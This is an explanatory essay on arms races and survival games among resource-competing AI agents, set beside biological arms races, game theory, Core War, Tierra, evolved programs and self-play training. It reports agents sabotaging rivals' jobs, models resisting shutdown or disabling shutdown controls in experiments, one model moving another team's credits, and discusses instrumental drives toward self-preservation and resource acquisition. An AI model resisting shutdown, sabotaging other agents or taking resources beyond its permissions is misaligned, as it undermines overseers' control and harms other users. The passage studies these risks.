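# Arms races and survival games among AI agents that compete for resources

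## What would AI agents compete for, and what counts as an arms race between them?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through tools. People now run many agents side by side, and two of them can need the same resource. For example, one agent might have to rebuild a customer database by morning while another has to finish a set of simulations, on a server with enough memory for only one of these jobs. Both have administrator rights, so each can find and stop the other's program. If the database agent stops the simulations, the other agent might restart them and add a script that restarts them whenever they stop. The database agent might then write a script that checks for the simulations every few seconds and kills them. Both agents would then be spending part of the night on scripts that neither task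 required.

Biologists use the term "arms race" for a similar back-and-forth in which predators and prey build up speed, armour and poison against each other. Whether AI agents would do the same is a fairly new question. A narrower question is whether the build-up could happen even if every agent took only protective steps. The server example resembles a reported case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, reports sabotage among three agents that had conflicting tasks on one machine.

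### What agents can run short of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and then plans the next step. The language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's text into actions, such as commands on a computer. When the paper says that an agent "plans" or "competes", it means that the agent produces output one would associate with planning or competing in a person, and it doesn't imply human-like intent. Words like "rival" and "attack" should be read the same way.

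Each turn of the loop uses resources. A resource is anything a task draws on that another agent's use can reduce or block, and computing power is the obvious example. In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 command-line tasks at once on a desktop machine with 4 GB of memory. Eleven failed because the agents' peaks in memory use coincided, although the tasks that succeeded used only about 15% of the memory on average. Each agent worked in a container, a walled-off environment from which it could not see the others. Zou and colleagues point out that an agent in that position may retry a failed command, which makes the shortage worse.

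Agents also share a connection to the language model. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents on one account with a model provider, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers meter use). The right to change a shared file can also be scarce. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents at the coding-tool company Cursor that had to take a lock before they could update the file listing who was doing what. Some held the lock too long or did not release it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Agents can also run short of money and access rights. The test tasks in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) include an agent short of cloud credits that can reach another team's balance, and an agent with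 a small quota of processors that can reach an account with a bigger one.

Scheduling can relieve much of this scarcity. When a scheduler held back commands until there was room for them, all 75 of Zou and colleagues' tasks succeeded, and they took slightly less time than without it. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that starting their agents five seconds apart would have saved all eleven. Agents have little reason to compete when waiting their turn resolves the shortage. Conflict is harder to avoid when two tasks need the same server to end up in different states, or when both have the same deadline and only one can meet it.

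### Why an agent would act to keep running

An AI agent can lack any fear of ending and still act to keep running, because it cannot finish most tasks if someone stops or displaces it. This argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess robot. The robot plays no more chess if someone turns it off, so any action that allows this scores very low by its own measure. More energy, matter and time would help it play better, as they would help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess includes no penalty for harming whoever had those resources before.

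Omohundro was imagining a person unplugging the robot, but its chess would stop just the same if a rival program did it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 text that uses the same robot, adds that a system can guard against destruction by making copies of itself and spreading them out. The copies need machines to run on, so they leave less computing capacity for other agents.

Critics told Omohundro that his argument anthropomorphised machines, or held only for creatures that had evolved. The reply in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) was that the argument requires only that an agent has a goal and can't achieve it while switched off, with exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off. That seems right, but a better objection is that training and instructions may give the agent other goals too. Omohundro's own abstract said the drives would be present "unless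 explicitly counteracted", and Thorstad (2026) presses this qualification in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. The chess robot has only one goal, but predicting what an agent with several will do requires knowing all of them and how much weight each has.

Experiments support Thorstad to a fair degree. Thorstad discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.

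Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found much lower rates in tasks that resembled ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven such tasks under eight sets of conditions. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which most conditions forbade. One shortcut was to disable the controls about to shut down the agent's machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37. When the official steps left one budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

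Omohundro's argument explains why an agent might resist, and training and instructions determine how often it does. The result for blocked procedures is still the most worrying here, because a rival that takes over a machine blocks the honest route to finishing the task, and the models broke rules most when that route was blocked. None of the seven tasks included a rival, so we can only guess how far the finding applies to competition between agents.

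### Crowding, contest and attack

Crowding occurs when agents get in each other's way without aiming to, because they all draw on one pool and it runs low. The failures on Zou and colleagues' desktop machine were an example. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) presents a simple model of crowding in which agents that cannot communicate each decide at every step whether to request one unit of a resource with a fixed capacity. If too many ask, they overload it.

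In a contest, agents spend effort to improve their chance of getting the resource, and they can't recover that effort whether they win or lose. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that polled the system thirty times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

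In an attack, one agent disables another agent or its work, for example by killing its program, locking its account or deleting its files. The affected agent may be unable to tell an attack from crowding, even when the difference is plain to an outside observer. Zou and colleagues note that when memory runs out, the program that fails is not always the one that used too much. An agent in a container sees only that its job has died, so it could easily mistake bad luck for sabotage and respond as if it had been attacked.

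In the bar model, an agent that misses out in one round carries on in the next. In a survival game, agents that run out of a resource, or that others eliminate, drop out for good. For *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five agents running on GPT-5.6 a budget of tokens and told them to live as long as possible. The agents could use a command to draw tokens from a common pool. The instructions did not mention that entering another agent's name in the same command would take tokens from that agent.

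Removing agents changes the population even if none of them cares about survival. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten keep going and return with the catch. Bariach then asks how many will turn back next time. If boats that returned empty also went out of business, the fleet would soon consist of the ten that kept going. Reid and colleagues include the same pressure among their risk factors for AI agents, noting that repeated interactions favour strategies that outcompete peers, whatever the agents' owners intended.

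An arms race is a sequence in which each side's improvement in attack or defence gives the other a reason to improve. If one agent kills another's program once, that is an attack but not an arms race. Escalation is a series of responses in which each step uses more resources or does more harm than the one it answers. Arms races and escalation usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Two agents that take turns finding ways to hide their files from each other using fewer resources are in an arms race that does not escalate. Agents that respond to a memory shortage with more and more retries are escalating, but they are not in an arms race because none of them is improving its attack or defence.

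### The choice to arm, in numbers

Game theory helps explain why two agents might both arm when both would prefer that neither did. In a new version of the shared server example, the two jobs can split a twelve-hour night. An agent arms by running a script that stops the other agent's job and guards its own, and the script takes three hours of machine time. Each agent's payoff is the number of hours of useful work it completes.

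If neither agent arms, each gets six hours. If only one arms, the other works for one hour before the script finds it. The armed agent gets the remaining eleven hours but loses three to the script, which leaves eight. If both arm, the scripts cancel out and the agents split the machine evenly, but each loses three of its six hours to its script. Each cell lists Agent A's payoff first.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
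|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A arms** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A best reply is the choice that gives an agent the most, given what the other does. If B holds off, A gets eight hours by arming and six by holding off. If B arms, A gets three by arming and one by holding off. Arming is A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to arm, which gives each three hours, half of what each would get if both held off.

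The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the script used six hours, neither agent would arm, because arming would reduce an agent's completed work from six hours to five against an unarmed rival and from one hour to none against an armed one. In this example, arming increases an agent's completed work only if the script uses less than five hours.

Agents built on the same model may still arm, even though they tend to choose alike. If two agents are bound to make the same choice, both do better by not arming, because each gets six hours instead of three. But Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game with this pattern of payoffs, and let them talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all defected (the equivalent of arming) at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

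This contest becomes an arms race only when the agents improve from one night to the next. Suppose each finds a better script, which beats the old one but uses four hours. Once both have switched, they still split the machine evenly, but each completes two hours of work instead of three. If the scripts come to use five hours, an agent whose rival runs one completes one hour of work whether or not it runs its own, so the race can go no further.

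The script in this example both attacks and protects. It is harder to say whether steps an agent takes purely for its own protection can set off the same sequence. This is the worry behind the security dilemma, where one party's safety measures make another less safe. Protective steps escalate only if three conditions all hold: one agent's protection harms another agent's safety or work, the other agent responds, and the losses grow over the rounds. An agent that backs up its files to a disk nobody else needs harms no one. The agents at Cursor that held on to their locks did delay everyone else's work, but Lin reports that the others mostly waited, which doesn't count as a response. Two agents that each install one guard script and then stop have harmed and responded to each other, but their loss stays at three hours a night. The agents in the opening example meet the test only if they keep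 exchanging scripts and lose more in each round than in the last.

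## How do arms races in nature start, and what stops them?

An arms race in nature starts when a new trait in one group of living things changes which traits help another group survive and breed. Suppose some foxes run a little faster than others. They catch more rabbits, mostly slow ones, so fast rabbits leave more young and the next generation is faster on average. Slow foxes then go hungry more often, and the foxes get faster too. No fox or rabbit has to intend any of this. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called a response like the rabbits' a counter-adaptation and argued that a long exchange of such responses can turn into runaway escalation.

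An arms race in nature is symmetric if both sides build up the same kind of trait, and asymmetric if they develop different kinds, as attackers and defenders do. Either type can occur between species or within one.

| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Two kinds of tree that grow taller to reach the light | Males that grow bigger weapons to fight each other |
| **Asymmetric** | Fox and rabbit, cuckoo and host bird | Queen and worker ants, over how many males to raise |

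*Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) includes plants that grow tall to capture sunlight among its examples of conflict. If every tree in a forest doubles its height, the forest catches no more light, but each tree has a longer trunk to build and maintain. A tree that stayed short would avoid the extra growth but end up in its neighbours' shade. The two agents that each lost three hours a night to their guard scripts were stuck in the same way. Dawkins and Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead, for example by eating different food.

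Dawkins and Krebs's main example of an asymmetric race was the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the chick. Host birds are very good at spotting cuckoo eggs but very bad at spotting cuckoo nestlings. They thought the idea of an arms race might help explain this, since one side can be ahead at one stage of a contest and far behind at another.

Some conflicts never become arms races. Queller and Strassmann point out that if better hunters reduce the number of prey, hunters and prey may meet so rarely that the prey no longer need to respond.

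### The life-dinner principle

Dawkins and Krebs also expected prey to stay ahead of predators, because natural selection should act more strongly on prey. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses one misses a meal and may still breed later. They called this the life-dinner principle.

The argument seems obvious, but it moves from the stakes of one chase to the effect of many chases over a lifetime. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested that step with two mathematical models. In the first, an animal's success in evolution is proportional to how long it lives. Let R be the number of rabbits and F the number of foxes. Each fox makes *a* attacks a year, and a share *p* of them succeed. Rabbits die of other causes at rate *m* and foxes at rate *n*, and *b* measures how sensitive foxes are to hunger. Average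 lifespans are then:

rabbit: 1 / (*m* + *a* × *p* × F/R)

fox: 1 / (*n* + *b* / (*a* × *p*))

The strength of selection is the percentage by which an animal lengthens its life when it does slightly better than others of its kind in a chase. Selection is stronger on rabbits only if:

*b* < (*a* × *p*)² × (F/R) × (*n*/*m*)

The ratio F/R matters a lot because prey usually outnumber their predators. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten attacks a year, 20% of them succeed, and *m*, *n* and *b* all equal 1. If there are as many foxes as rabbits, a rabbit that cuts its own risk per attack to 19% lives about 3.4% longer, while a fox that raises its success to 21% lives about 1.6% longer, so the life-dinner principle holds. With a hundred rabbits to each fox, the same improvement lengthens the rabbit's life by only 0.1%, while the fox still gains 1.6%. The average rabbit then faces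 so few attacks that being good at escaping them hardly matters. Dawkins had also proposed this effect, in 1982, as the rare-enemy principle, but nobody seems to have put the two principles into one model of predators and prey before.

McLean and colleagues therefore confirm part of the original idea. If everything else is equal, the more easily predators survive missed meals, the weaker the selection on them. But if hunting and hunger were the only causes of death for both animals, selection on both would be equally strong in the model, however well foxes coped with hunger. Other factors also often outweigh the effect of surviving missed meals, and research on food webs finds that traits for catching food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture.

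The second model tracks the evolution of running speed in predators and prey. Speeds vary around an average in each species, and the faster animal wins each chase. Extra speed changes the capture rate most when the two averages are equal. When they are four standard deviations apart, the effect is about 2% of its peak, so even the slower side gains little by speeding up slightly. In many cases, both species kept getting faster while the share of successful attacks levelled off. Where prey were very numerous, nearly every attack ended up succeeding. The success rate never fell to near zero, because predators that nearly always fail come under strong pressure to improve. The model assumes that being fast has no drawbacks and that both populations stay constant, so its races, unlike real ones, can go on for ever.

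### The Red Queen and escalation

Red Queen dynamics are continual adaptation that only keeps a competitor level, as when two species both get faster but neither gains ground. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 and named it after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run fast to stay in the same place. He wanted to explain why groups of species seemed as likely to die out after a long history as after a short one. He proposed that a species' enemies keep adapting too, so past adaptation gives no lasting safety. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that later researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but that the wider idea of perpetual adaptation has remained influential.

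Queller and Strassmann describe an experiment that supports that wider idea. Researchers let one virus evolve alongside the bacterium it infects, and another alongside bacteria they kept from evolving. The virus with the evolving opponent diverged twice as far genetically from its ancestor.

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three forms of Red Queen dynamics. Only one is escalation, in which both sides push a trait such as speed further in one direction. In a chase, the victim keeps changing in new directions and its enemy follows. In the fluctuating form, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common themselves. This cycle can continue indefinitely without either side becoming more heavily armed.

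The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that enemies are the most important source of natural selection and that the dangers they pose have increased over geological time. Vermeij set out this escalation hypothesis most fully in the 1987 book *Evolution and Escalation*. Much of the evidence comes from seashells. Thick and spiny shells became more common as predators that could crush or drill shells spread through the seas.

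The Red Queen hypothesis is about relative position, so it predicts that a species will be no safer after a million years of adaptation. Vermeij's hypothesis is about the absolute level of armament, which can rise whether or not any species becomes safer. It also doesn't require the two sides to respond to each other. Snails adapt to crabs, but crabs may evolve stronger claws mainly because they have to deal with other crabs and with their own predators. Armament can therefore build up across a whole community without an arms race between any particular pair of species.

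### Newts and garter snakes

Biologists have measured the arms race between newts and garter snakes in unusual detail. Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live along the west coast of North America, carry the poison tetrodotoxin in their skin. It blocks the channels that let sodium into nerve and muscle cells, and muscles cannot contract without that sodium. Some newts carry up to 14 mg, enough to kill ten to twenty people. Common garter snakes in many places can eat these newts because changes in the snakes' muscle channels make it harder for the poison to bind.

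In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (2008), Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie compared newts and snakes at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the poison in 383 newts and used earlier tests of resistance in 2,449 snakes, defined as the dose that halved a snake's crawling speed. The average amount of poison per newt ranged from undetectable to 4.69 mg across sites. Snakes were generally more resistant where newts were more poisonous (rank correlation 0.71). *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (2020) reports the same link among populations along a north-south line.

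A correlation like this can't show whether a race is still running, so Hanifin and colleagues estimated what would happen if an average snake at each site ate the local newts. A snake that keeps more than 85% of its speed is effectively unharmed, and one left with less than 15% is immobilised or dead. If every newt at a site would leave the snake above 85%, or every one would leave it below 15%, a bit more poison or resistance makes no difference, so selection doesn't favour a change in either species. This was true at ten of the 28 sites, and at all ten the average snake could eat any local newt effectively unharmed.

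At six of the ten sites, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so the race had probably never started there. At the other four, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous, but the snakes could eat them without harm and had apparently escaped the race, at least for now.

This is the opposite of what the life-dinner principle predicts. One likely reason is that a snake can die from swallowing the wrong newt, so the predator's life is at stake too. It may also have helped the snakes that a few changes to a single protein can increase resistance enormously.

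The jump seems to have slowed the snakes down. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large-effect mutations generate trade-off between predatory and locomotor ability*, studied the most resistant version of the channel, which occurs in California and differs from the ancestral one by four changes. Blocking half of these channels took 260 times as much poison, but the channels also needed a stronger electrical signal to open. Newborn Californian snakes with the resistant version crawled more slowly than those with the ancestral one. Hague and colleagues found no such difference in the Pacific Northwest, where resistance has not gone as far, which suggests that resistance slows snakes only late in the race.

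Del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (*Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, 2023) tested muscles from two species of garter snake. Resistant muscles twitched with about a third of the force of sensitive ones in one species, and about a fifth in the common garter snake. When the researchers put the snakes' mutations into rat channels, each channel conducted 29% less in one case and 54% less in the other. They did not see the change in opening voltage that Hague and colleagues had found in a snake channel, so the mechanism is still unclear. Peer reviewers for *eLife* also noted that something other than the channels could have weakened the muscles. Slow, weak snakes are presumably easier for birds and mammals to catch, but neither study measured survival.

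### How races end

An arms race can stop when the harmful side effects of escalating grow too large. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which a bacterium's resistance and a virus's infectivity both rose at first. Resistance increasingly harmed the bacteria in other ways, until they could no longer keep increasing it. After that, types of bacteria and virus replaced one another without either side becoming stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are poorer and resistance harms the bacteria more, the same two species did not escalate at all.

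A defence can also conflict with other needs. In California, the version of the snakes' channel that resists newt poison goes from most common to less common than the ancestral version within about 150 km. Hague and colleagues suggest that snakes benefit from resistance where newts are poisonous, but that speed matters more where they aren't.

If a defence remains a burden after the threat has faded, a species may lose it, which makes attack worthwhile again and can set off a new cycle. Brockhurst and colleagues see signs of this in wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them. They also read the mismatches between newts' poison and snakes' resistance as a hint of decline after escalation. Hanifin and colleagues, who collected those data, disagree because they found no mismatched sites with intermediate levels of poison or resistance. Such sites would be expected if populations that had escaped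 the arms race were returning to lower levels. Losing a defence can be disastrous. Birds on Guam had lost theirs in the absence of predators, and the brown tree snake wiped them out when it arrived.

Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways an arms race can end. One side can go extinct. One side can also reach its best possible state and so keep the other from reaching its own, and the snakes at the four escaped sites may be close to this. Or both sides can settle at a point that suits each of them, as flowers and bees seem to have done.

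A species can also leave an arms race by tolerating the harm. Biologists use "resistance" for traits that make an enemy less successful and "tolerance" for traits that reduce the damage the enemy does. Queller and Strassmann list shade tolerance as a plant's alternative to growing tall. A shade-tolerant plant takes no light from its taller neighbour, so it doesn't put pressure on the neighbour to grow taller still, as resistance would.

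### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The comparison with AI agents works best where someone copies agents, or parts of them, according to how well they do. Suppose a company runs fifty agents with slightly different instructions, and each week replaces the ten that finish the least work with copies of the ten that finish the most. An instruction that happens to make agents block their rivals could spread through the fifty, even if nobody asked for it and no agent planned it. Experimenters have bred fighting programs for the game Core War in much the same way. When two agents meet for only one night on a server, selection has no time to act, so any build-up has to come from what the agents work out and try as they go.

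The life-dinner principle transfers poorly to AI agents. A dead rabbit has no more young, but if one agent kills another's program, the underlying model is unharmed and the owner can restart the program. Outside a survival game, both agents therefore risk losing only the resources they compete for. The rare-enemy principle may transfer better. If an agent meets a hostile rival once in ten thousand tasks, its developer gains little from a defence that slows down all ten thousand. By the reasoning of McLean and colleagues, that would leave the rare attacker well ahead.

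Foresight is a bigger difference between AI agents and animals. Newts can't choose to make less poison now to avoid facing more resistant snakes later. An agent that expects to share a server with the same rival every night might predict that a better script would help for one night and then lead to a stalemate that uses more resources, and decide not to write it. But foresight could also speed up an arms race, because an agent can prepare for an attack that nobody has made, or strike first because it expects one. It is hard to say in general which effect would be stronger.

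Agents can also talk, which animals do only in a limited way. Some gazelles leap conspicuously when they notice a predator. Queller and Strassmann explain that the leap shows the predator that the gazelle is alert and healthy, and that both avoid a pointless chase if the predator gives up. Agents can be far more specific. For example, one could propose that it use the server until midnight and the other use it from then until morning. But a message takes much less effort than a leap, so it is easier to fake. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk, and all of them still defected. An agreement is more likely to last if neither side gains by breaking it, as with the flowers and bees.

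Copying probably changes the race most. An agent that finds its rival's script on a shared disk can run it within seconds, whereas a newt cannot acquire a snake's resistance by meeting one. A developer can also send a new defence to every copy of an agent after a single attack. A lead like the one snakes hold at the four sites where they have escaped the arms race would therefore be hard to keep. Races would probably be faster, and the two sides would look more alike. Human history offers a rough parallel. Queller and Strassmann observe that people have largely defeated their predators, which could not evolve fast enough to counter guns and traps, but also have arms races with each other, in which both sides learn.

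The drawbacks of maintaining a defense may limit arms races less among agents than among snakes. A resistant snake lives with its altered muscles all the time, whereas an agent can store a guard script and run it only when needed. Some plants do something similar, making poisons only when something attacks them. An agent can easily disarm by stopping the script, but this makes its rivals little safer because it could restart the script a moment later.

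Finally, developers and users choose which agents to keep, much as breeders choose animals, so they could drop agents that waste the night fighting. Whether they would depends on what they measure. In the server example, a guard script raises an agent's output whatever its rival does. A user who looks only at completed work will therefore keep an agent that runs one, even though every user would get more done if no agent ran one. A developer who also checks how an agent got its work done can select against the scripts.

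## What happens when programs evolve or train against each other?

Programs that evolve or train against each other develop attacks and defences in turn, including many that nobody designed. The results over many rounds vary more. Later programs can be stronger by some outside measure, but programs can also stop improving or cycle through strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The outcome has depended heavily on how the experimenters set up the competition.

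### Core War and Tierra

In the programming game Core War, which D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created in 1984, programs compete for the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of 8,000 addresses, and the programs take turns executing one instruction at a time. A program can write anywhere in the ring, including over its opponent's instructions. If the opponent then reaches an instruction the machine can't execute, the opponent stops running. The last program running wins.

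An early program called Dwarf has only four instructions. It writes a zero into every fifth address around the ring, so it eventually hits any program longer than four instructions that stays in one place. The opponent has to keep moving, repair the damage or hit Dwarf first. Jones also wrote a purely defensive program, which kept a spare copy of itself and checked it for damage. It survived some attacks but not all.

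Core War players found no single best strategy. Replicators fill the memory with copies of themselves, so a bomber like Dwarf struggles to wipe them out. Scanners search for an enemy before they attack, which works well against replicators, but a bomber's stray zeros mislead them. Players call replicators paper, scanners scissors and bombers stone. If everyone writes programs to beat the most common type, the three types can take turns being most common without the programs getting any better overall. Darwin, a similar game at Bell Labs in 1961, levelled off instead. Within a few weeks, Robert Morris had written a program that nobody could beat, and the game ended.

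*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs changed without a programmer. The biologist Thomas Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copying was slightly unreliable, so some offspring differed from their parents. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began removing programs, mostly old ones and those that had made many errors. Nobody scored the programs, but those that copied themselves faster became more common.

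No program in Tierra could overwrite another, but any program could read and run another's instructions. Parasites that relied on this soon evolved. In one case, a change to a single bit made a program miscalculate where it ended and copy only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no instructions for copying, but it could run a neighbour's. This didn't damage the neighbour directly, but the neighbour now had to compete for memory with a shorter program that reproduced faster.

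Some programs of 79 instructions then turned out to resist the parasites. Later, one parasite of 51 instructions overcame this resistance, though fourteen others of the same length could not. Another kind of host exploited the parasites. When a parasite began to run such a host's copying instructions, the host kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy itself. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, and short cheating programs occupied the space between them and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

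"I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger. His surprise is meaningful because nobody had written an attack or a defence into the first program, although Ray had decided which actions were possible. Tierra's programs could not overwrite each other, so their arms race was about stealing from each other, whereas Core War programs try to kill each other.

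The programs evolved at a very uneven pace. In the longest runs, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion simulation steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million steps. A long stable period is therefore weak evidence that an arms race has ended.

### How Digital Red Queen works

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), named after Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, uses a language model to evolve Core War programs. Most random changes to a Core War program break it, and earlier attempts to evolve such programs had mostly succeeded only in small memories. A language model given a manual for the game's programming language makes fewer useless changes.

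The procedure starts with one program, *w*₀. In the first round, a search looks for a program *w*₁ that beats it. In the second round, the search looks for a program *w*₂ that does well in a battle against both *w*₀ and *w*₁, and so on. In round *t*, the new champion is:

*w*ₜ = the program *w* with the highest expected Fitness(*w*; *w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Earlier champions do not change. The researchers also tried having each new program face only the last champion or the last three.

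Within each round, the search keeps a grid of programs, sorted by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each square holds the best program found so far with that behaviour. The search picks a program at random and prompts the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to improve it. The new version then fights, and it replaces the program in its square if it scores higher. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single square, the search did noticeably worse, which suggests that weak programs can be useful starting points later.

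The language model in this procedure only generates mutations. It doesn't take part in the battles or receive their results. Larger models made no significant difference in early trials.

Fitness depends on how long a program survives and how many others survive with it. If *N* programs fight for *T* steps, then:

Fitness of program *i* = the sum over all steps of (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ / (number of programs still running)

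*A*ᵢ is 1 while program *i* is running and 0 after it dies. If two programs fight for 80,000 steps and both survive, each scores 1. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5, gaining the 0.5 that the other lost.

This formula gives little reward for pure defence. A program that protects itself perfectly but never attacks scores 1 against an equally durable opponent, which counts as a tie. It can score more only if the opponent dies. Fighting also destroys nothing of value, because the scores add up to *N* as long as at least one program is running, and Core War programs, unlike the two agents that armed themselves on a shared server, have no other work to lose.

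### What the evolved programs became

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. Before any evolution, a program from the language model beat 1.7% of them on average. After 1,000 search steps against each target, the resulting specialists together beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. A search can find a weakness in almost every program, but the program that exploits it usually does poorly against the others, so winning one round of an arms race does not necessarily make an agent stronger in general.

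Facing a series of opponents made the programs better against other opponents too. The researchers ran the full procedure from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that were not part of the race. The average share of these programs that a champion beat or tied, which the paper calls its generality, rose over the rounds. One evolved program beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied another 4%.

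The rise in generality is limited evidence, though, because generality measures how a program does against a fixed set of opponents that had not adapted to it. A champion with high generality could still lose to a program evolved specifically to beat it, and the specialists' results show how often that works.

The champions also changed less from round to round, partly because of the design. The second champion in a series makes up half the opposition for the next program, and the twentieth only a twentieth, so each new champion changes the task less. The change slowed roughly along a logarithmic curve, on which full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

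More surprisingly, champions from separate runs came to behave alike. Kumar and colleagues described each program's behaviour by its scores against all the human programs, and over time these profiles grew more similar across the 96 runs. The variety of the code, measured on numerical summaries of the text, stayed about the same. The researchers compare this to the way mammals and insects evolved eyes separately. The effect was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. If it held for real agents, a defender could prepare for a typical style of attack, but a filter that looked for known pieces of code would miss most such attacks.

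That style seems to rely heavily on being hard to stop. The programs that scored best across the search grids tended to start many parallel processes, all of which an attacker has to stop. Among programs with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better.

Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles, which they defined as three programs *a*, *b* and *c* where *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new program had to face up to ten earlier champions instead of only the last one. A program that trains only against the latest opponent can lose its ability to beat older ones, so old strategies work again. Whether programs keep improving or go in cycles therefore depends partly on how many past opponents they train against. Developers who test an agent only against the latest attacks run the same risk, and keeping old attacks and testing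 against all of them should reduce it.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also learn new strategies through training instead of evolution. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents learned through self-play, practising against copies of themselves, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. One to three hiders played against as many seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise. Seekers received the opposite score. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game.

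At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.

The researchers expected the race to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

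All of these strategies came from a reward that had no terms for boxes or ramps. Each new strategy changed what the other team had to be good at, as in the exchanges between foxes and rabbits. The hiders' defences also came to require more work, while their preparation time stayed the same. Their last defence, locking the boxes, was only partly successful. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

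The researchers acknowledged that the number of strategies in this world is limited and that the agents would probably not get past the sixth stage. The race levelled off largely because the agents had nothing left to discover. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less between games. An agent on a real server has many more objects to work with, and box riding suggests that some of the important moves will be ones the environment's builders didn't know were possible.

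### Attack and defence in Go

In hide-and-seek, agents answered each defence with a new kind of move. Research on the board game Go was less reassuring, because attackers kept exploiting much the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, and the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict its moves.

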